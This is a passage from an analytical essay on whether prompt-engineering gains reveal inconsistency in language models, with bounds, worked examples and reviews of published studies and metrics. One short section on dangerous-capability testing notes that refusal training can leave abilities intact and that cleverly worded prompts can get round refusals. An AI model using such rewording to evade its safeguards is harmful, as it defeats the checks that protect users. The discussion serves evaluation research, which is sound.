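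Counting flips also misses changes from one wrong answer to another. In *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026), for example, researchers changed the documents a model could search, not the prompt. In one set of questions, they found 40 for which the answer changed in meaning and the change held up when they repeated each run. For 35 of the 40, none of the answers exactly matched the reference answer, so an exact-match score did not change.

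### The bound for sampled answers

With greedy decoding, a model gives essentially one answer to each prompt. If an evaluator samples answers at random, each prompt instead produces a probability distribution over possible answers. Suppose the answers are grouped by meaning, and the model gives answer *y* with probability *P*(*y*) under the old prompt and *Q*(*y*) under the new one. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

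TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|, summed over all answers *y*

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. For example, a model might answer the question about the capital of France as follows.

| Answer | Old prompt | New prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| Lyon | 30% | 10% | −20 |
| Marseille | 10% | 18% | +8 |

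Without their signs, the changes add up to 40 points, and half of that is 20 points, or 0.20. The formula halves the sum because the sum counts the same probability twice, once for the answers that lose it and once for the answers that gain it. The distance is the amount of probability that moved from some answers to others.

The correct answer cannot gain more probability than the total that moved. In the example, Paris gained 12 of the 20 points and Marseille gained the other 8. For a correct answer *c*,

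*Q*(*c*) − *P*(*c*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

If an item has several correct answers, the same holds for their combined probability. Averaging both sides over all the items gives

gain in expected accuracy ≤ average total variation distance

If a new prompt raises a model's expected accuracy by 12 points, then on average at least 12% of the probability for each item must have moved to answers with different meanings. This also holds for greedy decoding, where the distance for an item is 1 if the two answers differ in meaning and 0 if they agree.

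Counting disagreements between sampled answers would be misleading. In the example, an answer sampled with the old prompt disagrees with one sampled with the new prompt 52% of the time, but two answers sampled with the old prompt disagree 54% of the time. Disagreement between prompts is therefore not by itself a sign that the prompt mattered.

### Whether the prompts make the same request

Many better prompts state the task more clearly than the old prompt did, or set a different task. Pecher and colleagues replaced the ambiguous cue "Sentiment:" with an instruction that named the task and the labels. The codebooks in Çelebi and Penczynski's study gave models the researchers' criteria for distinguishing categories. If a model changes its answer after the prompt defines the categories, it has not contradicted itself.

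A defender of the argument can reply that the engineer had the same intent with both prompts, and Raj and colleagues ask for consistent answers to prompts that mean the same thing or convey the same intent. But a model has only the text of the prompt, so the reply works only if a reader could have inferred the intent from the old prompt. Most people who saw a film review followed by "Sentiment:" would probably guess that they should call it positive or negative, but few could guess exactly where a group of economists drew the line between two levels of strategic thinking.

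An evaluator can test this by giving the old prompt to several competent people. If nearly all of them do the task the new prompt describes, the old prompt was clear enough and the two prompts express the same request. If they split between two interpretations, a response based on either is fair. For example, Bartsch and colleagues used number sequences that could continue in more than one way.

The narrow version of the argument covers only pairs of prompts that pass this test. The two prompts may, for example, be paraphrases, differ in tone or layout, or differ because one spells out what any competent reader would have understood from the other.

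### Whether the new prompt caused the flips

Step 3 holds even when answers vary by chance, because two sets of marks can't add up to different totals unless some of the marks changed. But chance, rather than the prompt, can cause the flips. An engineer who samples one answer per item may find flips, and even a gain, when running the same prompt twice.

The pattern of flips helps to separate the two explanations. If the prompt made no difference, each flip would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. A split at least as uneven as 12 gains and no losses would then occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries, while a split at least as uneven as 30 gains and 18 losses would occur about once in nine. The rise is 12 points in both cases, but the case with more flips is much weaker evidence that the new prompt helped.

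Defenders can answer this objection with better experiments. They can use greedy decoding, where few scores change between runs, or sample many answers to each prompt and estimate each prompt's expected accuracy. If they chose a prompt as the best of many, they also have to show that its gain holds on new items.

Defenders of the argument might say that a random contradiction is still a contradiction. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, argue that nobody should trust a model with high-stakes decisions if randomness alone often makes its answers logically inconsistent. That is a good reason for distrust, but it doesn't show that gains from prompt design are inconsistency. If a model's answers vary as much when a prompt is repeated as when it is reworded, the model is unstable, but the rewording isn't the cause.

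### Whether the answers differ in meaning

Two answers with the same meaning are either both right or both wrong, so a right answer and a wrong one must differ in meaning. Step 4 relies on this, but a scoring script can mark one of two equivalent answers as wrong. Hua and colleagues found that much of the variation between templates disappeared when a judge model scored the answers instead. A rise in score may therefore only mean that the new prompt produced answers the script could recognise.

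The defender can accept the correction and recalculate the gain from better marks, but some flips will usually remain. When people marked the answers in the study by Hua and colleagues, correctness still varied across the 12 templates for more than a quarter of the questions. A remaining flip may not be a contradiction, since "I don't know" doesn't contradict "Paris", but it is still an inconsistency, because semantic consistency requires equivalent answers.

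A few bad items weaken the bound without destroying it. Let *d* be the rise in accuracy, *q* the share of items on which the prompts make different requests, and *m* the share with a wrong mark under at least one prompt. At least a share *d* of the marks changed. Even if every bad item was among them,

share of inconsistent items ≥ *d* − *q* − *m*

If a new prompt raises the score by 12 points, but the two prompts make different requests on 3% of items and 4% of items are marked wrongly, the model was inconsistent on at least 5% of items (12 − 3 − 4). If this subtraction gives zero or less, the change in score does not by itself prove that the model was inconsistent.

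The same holds for a fall in accuracy, since the order of the prompts doesn't matter. For example, Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on reworded GSM8K problems, but the drop was smaller than the share of rewordings that human reviewers rejected, so it can't establish on its own that the models were inconsistent.

### A broader standard of consistency

The narrow version of the argument excludes gains from "Let's think step by step", because the sentence adds a request for written reasoning. The broad version counts them as inconsistency. Its standard, which is close to that of Romanou and colleagues, is that the model's answer should not change if a change to the prompt leaves the correct answer the same.

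Fluri and colleagues use a standard of this kind for questions whose answers nobody knows. They look for a rule that the correct answers must obey, then check whether a model's answers obey it. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives a lower figure, at least one forecast must be wrong, even if nobody can tell which.

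Chen and colleagues also come close to the broad version in an arithmetic test. They asked models for the value of an expression such as (2 × 3) + (6 / 2), and separately for 2 × 3. They then put the model's answer to the smaller problem into the original expression, so a model that answered 6 was asked for 6 + (6 / 2). Chen and colleagues treat the two long expressions as equivalent, although the second leaves less work to do. Every model, including GPT-4, solved the smaller problem correctly and gave matching answers to both long expressions less than 50% of the time. The models were from 2022 and 2023, and the prompts went straight from the question to the answer.

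Taken literally, the broad standard is too demanding, because it covers even a hint such as "The answer is Paris", which leaves the correct answer unchanged. Such hints could turn almost any wrong answer into an inconsistency, so a model would have to be always right to count as consistent. A workable version has to exclude prompt changes that add information about the answer, such as a hint or a codebook. It would still cover adding "Think step by step".

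### Reasoning unasked, or extra scratch paper

The best case for the broad version compares the model to a competent person. Someone who wants to multiply 47 by 86 correctly will work it out on paper without being told to. If a model gets the product right only after a user adds "think step by step", it already had a method that works. The original question also called for the right answer, so the reminder should have made no difference.

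Results from later models give this view some support. These models often reason without being asked, and in 2024 Vaugrante and colleagues found no average benefit from the added sentence. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) reports that detailed instructions can even make a strong model worse by interfering with reasoning it learned in training. If newer models no longer need the added sentence for the same kinds of question, the earlier gain reflected a shortcoming of the older models.

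Models often fail at a task and then succeed when a user rewords the request. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) takes this as evidence that developers can't reliably control whether models follow instructions. This view is compatible with calling the models inconsistent, since poor control would explain why equivalent instructions have different effects.

The best objection to the broad version is that people would also count as inconsistent if they did better with extra time or scratch paper. A student who gets 47 × 86 wrong in their head and right on paper has reached the limit of their mental arithmetic. Their answers differ because they had different means of working it out, and we would not normally say they responded inconsistently to the question's wording.

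Research on chess programs shows how to separate inconsistency from extra computation. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human, on 200,000 positions without pawns. Rotating or mirroring such a board doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 for 20% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 for 0.09%. When the researchers made Leela's search eight times longer, it failed their consistency checks 3 to 6.6 times less often.

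Fluri and colleagues compared equivalent boards at a fixed search length, then repeated the comparison with a longer search. They did not count a difference between the short and long searches as a failure. An evaluator could do the same with prompts by keeping the amount of reasoning fixed and changing only the wording. Different answers would then be evidence of inconsistency. Comparing short and long reasoning would measure how much the extra reasoning helps.

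It also matters whether the old prompt allowed the model to reason. If it said "Give only the letter of the correct option", a model that answered at once was following instructions. If the prompt set no such limit, the model failed to reason when it could have, and the broad version identifies a real fault. But that fault is in how the model uses its effort, and calling it inconsistency makes it harder to distinguish from a failure to recognise a paraphrase.

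Tools raise the same problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites a rise in GPT-4's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 53.9% to 84.3% when it was given special prompting and could run code. If both scores cover the same problems, at least 30% of the answers must have changed from wrong to right. But running code gave GPT-4 a far better way to calculate, and the review cites the result as evidence that ordinary tests underestimate what models can do.

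### A prompting method that also raises consistency

*Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, a 2023 follow-up by Raj and colleagues, provides a hard case for the argument because its prompting method, Ask-to-Choose, is meant to raise both accuracy and consistency across paraphrases. A helper model rewords a question in four ways, and the tested model answers each rewording. For each rewording, the tested model then chooses whichever seems most correct from a list of its own answers and an option for not knowing.

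If the method works, the model's final answers agree with one another more often than its direct answers did, and more of them are right. Some final answers must therefore differ from the direct ones, even though the model is more consistent within the new method.

The published results only partly fit this description. The table shows scores on reworded questions from TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, before and after Raj and colleagues applied the method. A paraphrase detector judged whether pairs of answers agreed. One accuracy measure counts the words an answer shares with reference answers, and the other, BLEURT, is a trained model that rates how similar the answer is to them.

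| Model | Agreement between answers | Accuracy by shared words | Accuracy by BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 53.9 → 88.9 | 42.1 → 41.0 | 43.9 → 45.5 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 43.6 → 77.5 | 27.9 → 28.1 | 38.0 → 40.7 |
| StableVicuna-13B | 38.5 → 15.6 | 40.1 → 44.2 | 43.1 → 63.4 |
| Llama 2-13B | 20.7 → 18.0 | 43.2 → 40.6 | 46.9 → 60.8 |

Raj and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 47% and a sevenfold rise in consistency, but these figures come from different models. StableVicuna gained 47% on BLEURT, but its answers became less consistent. Flan-T5 XL had the sevenfold rise, on a measure of the words its answers share. Agreement rose clearly in the two models trained to follow instructions, but their accuracy hardly changed, and text-davinci-003 lost a point on shared words.

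The accuracy figures are also doubtful. They measure similarity to reference answers, not the share of correct answers, so the flip bound doesn't apply to them. Without the new method, the tiny OPT-125M scored 48.3 on BLEURT, higher than text-davinci-003 with or without it. Small models can do relatively well on TruthfulQA because they have learned fewer popular falsehoods, but text that merely resembles a good answer may also score well. In one example, Llama 2 wrote a paragraph about the chemicals in hot peppers instead of choosing one of the options.

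The rise in agreement shows that answers changed, whatever happened to accuracy. Changing one of *n* answers affects *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so it moves the consistency score by at most 2/*n*. Changing a share *s* of the answers therefore moves the score by at most 2*s*. Agreement for text-davinci-003 rose by 35 points, so if the detector judged every pair correctly, at least 17.5% of the answers changed in meaning.

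It probably did not. After Ask-to-Choose, many answers were copies of the same option, and a detector recognises two identical sentences as equivalent more easily than two free-form sentences with the same meaning. Raj and colleagues also sampled the direct answers at random, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

Under the narrow version, a difference between the two methods is not evidence of inconsistency, because the final prompt lists candidate answers and asks the model to compare them, while the direct question does not. The whole procedure also takes six model calls per question. The case is hard because the model produced all the candidates itself and received no outside information, so the difference does count under the broad version. The method is another form of scratch paper, like writing down several attempts and then comparing them.

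When text-davinci-003 answered the four rewordings directly, only 54% of the pairs of answers agreed, by the detector's count. This is better evidence of inconsistency than the comparison between methods, because the four prompts made the same request and none of them added a list of options or extra steps.

The next version of the method, in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), adds the original question's correct answer to the list of options. This suits the paper's aim of producing consistent answers for training other models. But the prompt now contains outside information, so a gain from it would not show inconsistency under either version of the argument.

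### The same problem in people

People can also change their answers when the wording changes. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a gamble with the same average result, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain option, and only 22% chose it. If the groups were otherwise alike, then by the same reasoning as the bound for sampled answers, at least half of the people would have chosen differently with the other wording.

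Critics can dispute whether the descriptions are equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" could mean "at least 200". The experiment shows a change of preference rather than a gain in accuracy, because there is no correct choice. But it does show that people can be inconsistent even when they understand the language, since the participants understood the words in both descriptions.

People answer much more consistently when the change has no emotional weight. Jang and colleagues gave five annotators pairs of labelled sentences and asked, for example, whether one followed from the other. They then swapped the order of the sentences, or put the labels in brackets instead of putting a colon after them. On the English tests, the annotators gave the same answer 92% to 100% of the time, although they were right as little as 59% of the time. RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model, was more accurate than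 the annotators on one of these tests, but kept only 64% of its answers there when the sentences were swapped. Each annotator judged only 30 pairs and may have remembered some of them, so the human consistency figures are probably somewhat high.

### Which gains count

The table gives a verdict for each kind of gain. The broad version here excludes changes that add information about the answer.

| What raised the score | Narrow version | Broad version |
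|---|---|---|
| Different wording, tone or layout | Inconsistency | Inconsistency |
| Repeating the whole prompt | Inconsistency, since the request is the same word for word | Inconsistency |
| A clearer task or answer format | Inconsistency only if competent readers would have understood the old prompt | The same, since an unclear prompt has no single correct answer |
| Definitions, facts or examples that supply new information | Not inconsistency | Not inconsistency |
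| A request to reason in steps | Not inconsistency | Inconsistency, most plausibly if the old prompt left the model free to reason |
| Choosing among the model's own earlier answers | Not inconsistency | Inconsistency, if the answers really changed in meaning |
| Chance, or marks that misread the answers | Not inconsistency | Not inconsistency |

Prompt repetition is the hardest case for the narrow version of the argument. Leviathan and colleagues explained the gain by the model's extra chance to process the text, which makes repetition look like giving the model more time. But the user has asked for exactly the same thing with or without the repetition, so different answers are still inconsistent even if we know why they differ.

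The narrow version of the argument better explains what a gain shows about semantic consistency, because it separates changes in wording from changes in how the model can find an answer. Few engineered prompts change only the wording, so the whole gain rarely counts as inconsistency. Suppose a new prompt adds definitions and also rephrases the instruction, and accuracy rises by 12 points. If adding the definitions to the old instruction raises accuracy by 9 points, the other 3 come from rephrasing. If the answers are marked reliably and the gain holds up when the test is repeated, the model is inconsistent on at least 3% of the items.

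## What wording-dependent success says about capability

Suppose a model answers "Paris" to "What is the capital of France?" and "Lyon" to "Which city is France's capital?" These answers are conflicting evidence about whether it can name the capital of France. The model is inconsistent either way, but most people read a benchmark score as evidence of what a model can do, so evaluators have to decide whether a model like this has the capability.

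### Three answers

A single genuine success may be enough to show that a model has a capability. If a model multiplies two eight-digit numbers correctly after one prompt and fails after another, luck can't explain the success, because there are far too many possible wrong answers. The model must be able to do the calculation, and the second prompt failed to elicit it. Short answers are weaker evidence. Suppose each item in a four-option multiple-choice test is asked in 12 wordings. A model that guesses at random will be right at least once on 97% of the items, so an evaluator who accepted any success would credit it with knowing almost all the answers.

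The opposite view is that a capability has to hold across ordinary wordings. A student who can name the capital of France only when the question is worded in one exact way has probably memorized a sentence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of items tested under similar conditions. Under this definition, a single failure is not enough to show that a model lacks a capability, since the failure may come from ambiguous wording, a random slip or a script that misread the answer. Few models or people have capabilities that hold across every dialect, typo and tone of voice, so the requirement has to be limited to ordinary wordings, and it is difficult to decide which those are.

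Capability can also come in degrees. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), which studies how training changes a model's reasoning, starts from the probability that a model solves a given problem within a fixed compute budget. Success is practically impossible when this probability is below a tiny threshold ε, reliable when it is above a higher threshold δ, and limited to some attempts in between. An evaluator can extend this idea to wording by averaging the probability over a stated set of equivalent prompts.

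When rewording a prompt changes whether a model succeeds, a success rate describes its capability better than a plain yes or no, but an average can hide the pattern of failures. A rate of 50% could mean that the model answers every wording correctly half the time, or that it always succeeds with half the wordings and always fails with the rest. Trying the same prompt again can help in the first case, but only a new wording helps in the second. The rate that counts as reliable also depends on the use, since 95% may be plenty for a quiz but far too low for drug doses.

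### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. For example, native English speakers who accidentally say "I swimmed yesterday" still know the past tense of "swim".

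Researchers check whether a failure is only one of performance by removing a possible obstacle and testing again. Babies who drop their toys may not know that things fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore had babies watch puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests they expected those objects to fall.

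Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers tried teaching a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language instead, and he learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar.

A restricted choice of answers can be an obstacle too. Some image-recognition programs can only choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they confidently give certain meaningless patterns absurd-looking labels such as "crossword puzzle". Firestone describes an experiment in which people saw the same patterns and had to choose from a few of the same labels. They agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

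Firestone wrote mainly about image recognition, but *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction to language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that a task's extra demands can mask a model's capabilities.

On this view, a bad prompt keeps a model from performing as well as it can. If a model fails with the bare cue "Sentiment:" but labels the film review correctly after a clear instruction, it already had the competence. By contrast, a prompt that gives the answer away produces the right performance without the competence, since copying "Paris" from a hint takes no knowledge of geography.

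The distinction is harder to apply when only the wording changes. A baby's grip is separate from its understanding of gravity, but understanding questions is a large part of a chat assistant's job. The model that answers "Paris" to one wording and "Lyon" to another may well have learned the fact, but it lacks the broader capability of answering people's questions about capitals. People who disagree about whether it "has the capability" may be thinking of different capabilities.

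People can also use the idea of hidden competence to excuse any failure by blaming the prompt. The idea is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could turn out wrong, as in Nim's case. The prediction is that the model will succeed once a particular obstacle is removed, without any help with the answer.

### Telling a genuine success from a copied one

Philosophers often say that a person is able to do something, such as swim, if they would succeed when they tried. Models may not try in the human sense, but an evaluator can ask whether an output is best explained as an attempt at the task. By this standard, a model can do the task if its attempts reliably succeed under some conditions, including some choice of prompt.

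One way to tell whether a model is attempting a task is to change the prompt and compare the answers. If a model is really naming capitals, its answer should change when "France" becomes "Italy" but not when the question is reworded. With the prompt "Whatever country I name, reply Paris", the model answers correctly for France but gives the same answer for Italy, so its success doesn't count as naming capitals. Success with the hint "The answer is Paris" doesn't count either if the model follows a false hint just as readily.

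A codebook for labelling messages is different because the right label still depends on the message. Success with the codebook shows that a model can apply the researchers' criteria, but not that it had already learned them.

On this account, failure on a bad prompt doesn't count against a model, because success on one good prompt is enough to show the ability. The account also separates two ways a prompt can help. Worked examples often get the model to attempt the intended task, while a request to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

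Checking whether an answer stays the same when the prompt is reworded tests semantic consistency, so consistency becomes part of the evidence for capability. But an evaluator who discards every unstable answer, on the grounds that the model failed to identify the task, will judge the model only on the items where it is stable. A model with stable, correct answers to 10 items and erratic answers to the other 90 would then score 100%. Evaluators who use this test therefore need to report how many answers they discarded, and be wary of claiming a capability when few answers remain.

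### Best prompts and ordinary prompts

The 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that nobody can guarantee that a prompt is the best one for a task, so a score may understate what a model can do. Genuine successes show only the minimum a model can do, because another prompt might work where one has failed.

Wording-dependent success matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. Testers want to know whether anyone could get the model to help, and a determined person can try hundreds of prompts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is over 99%. The same model would look almost harmless if testers averaged its results over ordinary prompts.

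Training a model to refuse harmful requests can widen this gap, because it may make the model attempt a harmful task less often without removing the ability. Some cleverly worded prompts still get round the refusal. Testers therefore rely on elicitation, the search for prompts and other methods that bring out a model's best performance. A small amount of further training can also reveal an ability, since a model that learns a task very quickly probably had most of the ability already.

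Someone who asks a chat assistant about a drug dose writes one prompt in their own words, doesn't know which wording works best, and may be unable to recognise a wrong answer. A model that succeeds with the best of 50 prompts is of little use to them if it fails with theirs. They need a model that works reliably across the wordings people use, so the share of items it answers correctly under every tested wording matters more to them than the share it answers correctly under at least one.

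The purpose also affects how to compare models. Firestone notes that researchers studying how different species respond to rewards may give rats water and children stickers, because the same reward would not mean the same thing to both. Likewise, a fair comparison of what two models can do at their best may need a different prompt for each. But a comparison meant for users should use the kinds of prompts users write.

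### Whether high accuracy is enough

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that consistency largely follows from high accuracy. If it always did, evaluators could skip testing it separately. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film-review classification in IMDB to graduate-level science questions in GPQA.

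Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran every item in 24 configurations, which combined two versions of the template, two or four worked examples, three kinds of noise (none, spaces replaced by other characters, or random strings at both ends) and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on an item only if all 24 answers were the same. Across combinations of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. They conclude that robustness emerges once models master a task, that extremely high accuracy is a reliable sign of it, and that researchers may need to study it less as a separate property.

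The link between accuracy and consistency is partly arithmetic. If a model answers each item under 24 wordings and 97% of its answers are correct, errors can affect at most 24 × 3% = 72% of the items. On the remaining items, at least 28% of the total, all 24 answers must be correct and therefore the same.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues partly address this with a random baseline, which is the robustness a model would have if every answer had the same independent chance of being correct. For a model with accuracy *a*, this is approximately

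baseline = *a*²⁴

At 97% accuracy, the baseline robustness is 48%. On IMDB, the models' accuracy was between 95% and 97%, and their robustness was between 81% and 94%, well above the baseline.

But the baseline treats all items as equally hard. Suppose a model always answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. The model has an accuracy of 90% and a robustness of about 80%, while the baseline is only 8%. It beats the baseline by 72 points because its errors fall on the same questions, even though rewording one of those questions could easily change its answer. Beating the baseline therefore shows that some items are harder than others, which is not surprising.

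Differences between the datasets also account for much of the 92.4%. Average accuracy was 97% on IMDB and 45% on GPQA, so the figure largely reflects that models are steadier on easy tasks. Someone choosing a model for one task needs to know how models differ on that task, and accuracy can be a poor guide to those differences.

The clearest case is BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a text. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b each got about 94% of 2,400 answers right, and their accuracy differed by only one point. But the larger model gave mixed answers to 22 of the 100 questions and the smaller one to 44, so their robustness scores were 78% and 56%. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with so few questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge the difference but consider such effects modest compared with the overall trend.

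They also cite ToRR, a benchmark of reasoning about tables, where robustness and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 at the dataset level. Yet on one of its datasets, FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models (4%) and the highest robustness (63%). ToRR measures robustness by how much an item's score varies, so a model that always fails an item counts as perfectly robust on it.

The study supports the idea that a model that is erratic on a hard benchmark may be dependable on easier tasks. But it doesn't justify replacing consistency tests with accuracy scores. The configurations also mixed rewording with noise, sampling and different numbers of examples, so the results can't show how much of the variation came from wording.

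### What training for consistency shows

Training a model only to give the same answer however a question is phrased, without teaching it new facts, can help show why it fails on some wordings. If its accuracy improves, then in some of its earlier failures the model could probably already produce the right answer, but the wording didn't elicit it.

Pres and colleagues argue for this kind of training in their position paper. They say it only requires constraining behaviour that models can already produce, not teaching them new behaviour. They also expect judging whether two answers agree to be much easier than writing a consistent answer from scratch. They don't propose making models perfectly consistent, and they accept that the training may make models too rigid for tasks that depend on context.

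Choi trained three small models to restate a question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct. Each test question had three wordings, and Llama-3.1-8B had answered it correctly in every order of the options under only one or two of those wordings. The table shows the results before and after training. The spread is the average standard deviation of accuracy across the three wordings, converted from Choi's logarithmic score.

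| Model and subject | Accuracy | Spread across wordings, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

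Accuracy and consistency usually improved together, but in maths Llama became steadier and less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate and less steady.

These results are weak evidence about access. The models learned from example answers, so they may have picked up new knowledge or skills. Choi also tested the trained models with a prompt that asked for a paraphrase, while the untrained models got an ordinary prompt, so the prompt may account for some of the gains. Llama's improvement in consistency is probably exaggerated. Choi selected the items because Llama's answers to them varied, so almost any change to the model or the prompt would tend to make it look more consistent.

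*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because its method trains a model without the correct answers. The study used 11 classification datasets with 4 to 15 prompt templates each. The model answers each item under every template. If no answer appears under more than half of the templates, the method skips the item. Otherwise, it treats the majority answer as correct and trains the model to give it under all the templates. It also moves the model's probabilities under templates where it is less confident or disagrees with the majority towards those under the templates where it is most confident.

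For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of template pairs that led to the same answer rose by 11.6 points on average. Its F1 score, which is out of 100 and penalises both missing a label and using it wrongly, rose by 8.9 points. A Llama model of similar size gained 14.2 points in agreement and 8.0 in F1. The table shows the Qwen model's results on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | F1 | Agreement between templates |
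|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9% → 77.0% |
| ANLI R1 (whether one text follows from another) | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3% → 78.9% |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2% → 97.3% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3% → 75.2% |
| WiC (whether a word has the same sense twice) | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0% → 87.0% |

When Hejabi and colleagues trained the model on one dataset and tested it on another, F1 also rose in 74 of 80 cases, by 7.6 points on average. Facts learned from one dataset are unlikely to explain such broad gains. The model improved on templates it hadn't seen in training, too. Both results suggest that it had learned to handle prompts better, and that some of its earlier failures came from not using capabilities it already had.

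The size of the gains is a less certain measure of access. Labels did play a small part, because the researchers used F1 on labelled items to choose which version of the trained model to keep. They also scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options, which caused much of the variation between templates in Hua and colleagues' study. Training may have made these probabilities more informative under some templates without changing the answers the model would have written.

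On WSC and WiC, this kind of training raised agreement slightly but lowered F1, because the majority answers were unreliable and the model learned to repeat them. A majority vote can select an answer the model already gives under most wordings, but not one it rarely gives under any wording.

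## How to measure sensitivity to wording

Choi measured consistency by how much accuracy varied across wordings, and Hejabi and colleagues measured it by how often two templates led to the same answer. The same model can be consistent on one such measure and inconsistent on another.

In this example, two models answer a benchmark of ten items, each asked in five wordings. Model A answers six items correctly under all five wordings and the other four under none. Model B answers each item correctly under three wordings, which vary across items so that its score is the same for every wording. The table shows model B's results on five items, and the other five repeat the pattern.

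| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Both models score 60% with each of the five wordings, so an engineer could not raise either score by choosing among them. But model A gets the same questions right with every wording, while rephrasing can change model B's result on every question.

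A third model helps show what some measures miss. Model C answers all ten items correctly with wordings 1 to 3 and none with wordings 4 and 5, so its average is also 60%.

### Comparing the scores of whole prompts

The simplest measures use only the score that each prompt gets. If *s*ⱼ is the score with prompt *j*, and *s̄* is the average over *m* prompts, then

range = highest *s*ⱼ − lowest *s*ⱼ

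standard deviation = √( (1/*m*) Σ (*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)² )

The range and standard deviation are both 0 for models A and B. For model C, they are 100 and 49 points. These measures detect prompts that work badly overall, but they miss changes that cancel out across items. The range also depends on how many prompts the evaluator tries, since an extra prompt can widen it but never narrow it.

Mizrahi and colleagues built their measures from the same kind of scores. In their main test, they gave 16 open models about 240 versions of the instruction for each of ten LMENTRY tasks. They also gave the 11 largest of these models about 175 versions for each of 15 hard BIG-bench tasks. Each task had at most 100 items. They repeated the test on 14 other BIG-bench tasks, using 7 to 12 instructions per task that people had written after the models' training, and found similar variation. Four more models, all from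 OpenAI, took part in a smaller test.

To see whether the instructions ranked the models in the same order, they used Kendall's *W*. If *m* instructions each rank *n* models, *R*ᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks and *R̄* is the average of these sums,

*W* = 12 Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

*W* is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the hard BIG-bench tasks. On 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Such pairs are extreme cases, because 240 instructions form almost 29,000 pairs.

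Mizrahi and colleagues then proposed four ways to combine a model's scores, for different purposes:

- The best-prompt score is the highest score with any instruction. It suits a developer who will put every user's input into one fixed template and can choose the template.
- The average score is the mean over all instructions. They recommend it to developers presenting a new model.
- Saturation is 1 − (best-prompt score − average score).
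- The combined score is the best-prompt score multiplied by saturation. It suits someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many uses, where the model has to be both capable and steady.

On a rhyming task, for example, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged only 0.17 across prompts. Its saturation was therefore 0.43 and its combined score 0.32.

The gap between the best and the average score is the prompt-design gain, which an engineer would get by replacing a typical prompt with the best one. Saturation falls by this amount, so a larger gain counts against the model. That is reasonable if the prompts are true paraphrases and the scoring is reliable. But if some prompts also add definitions or ask for reasoning, a model gets a lower saturation for making good use of them.

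The combined score can also fall when a model's best prompt scores higher, even if its average stays the same. A model that averages 60% gets 0.60 if its best prompt also scores 60%, 0.64 if it scores 80%, and 0.60 again if it scores 100%. Models A, B and C therefore all have a combined score of 0.60, although they behave very differently.

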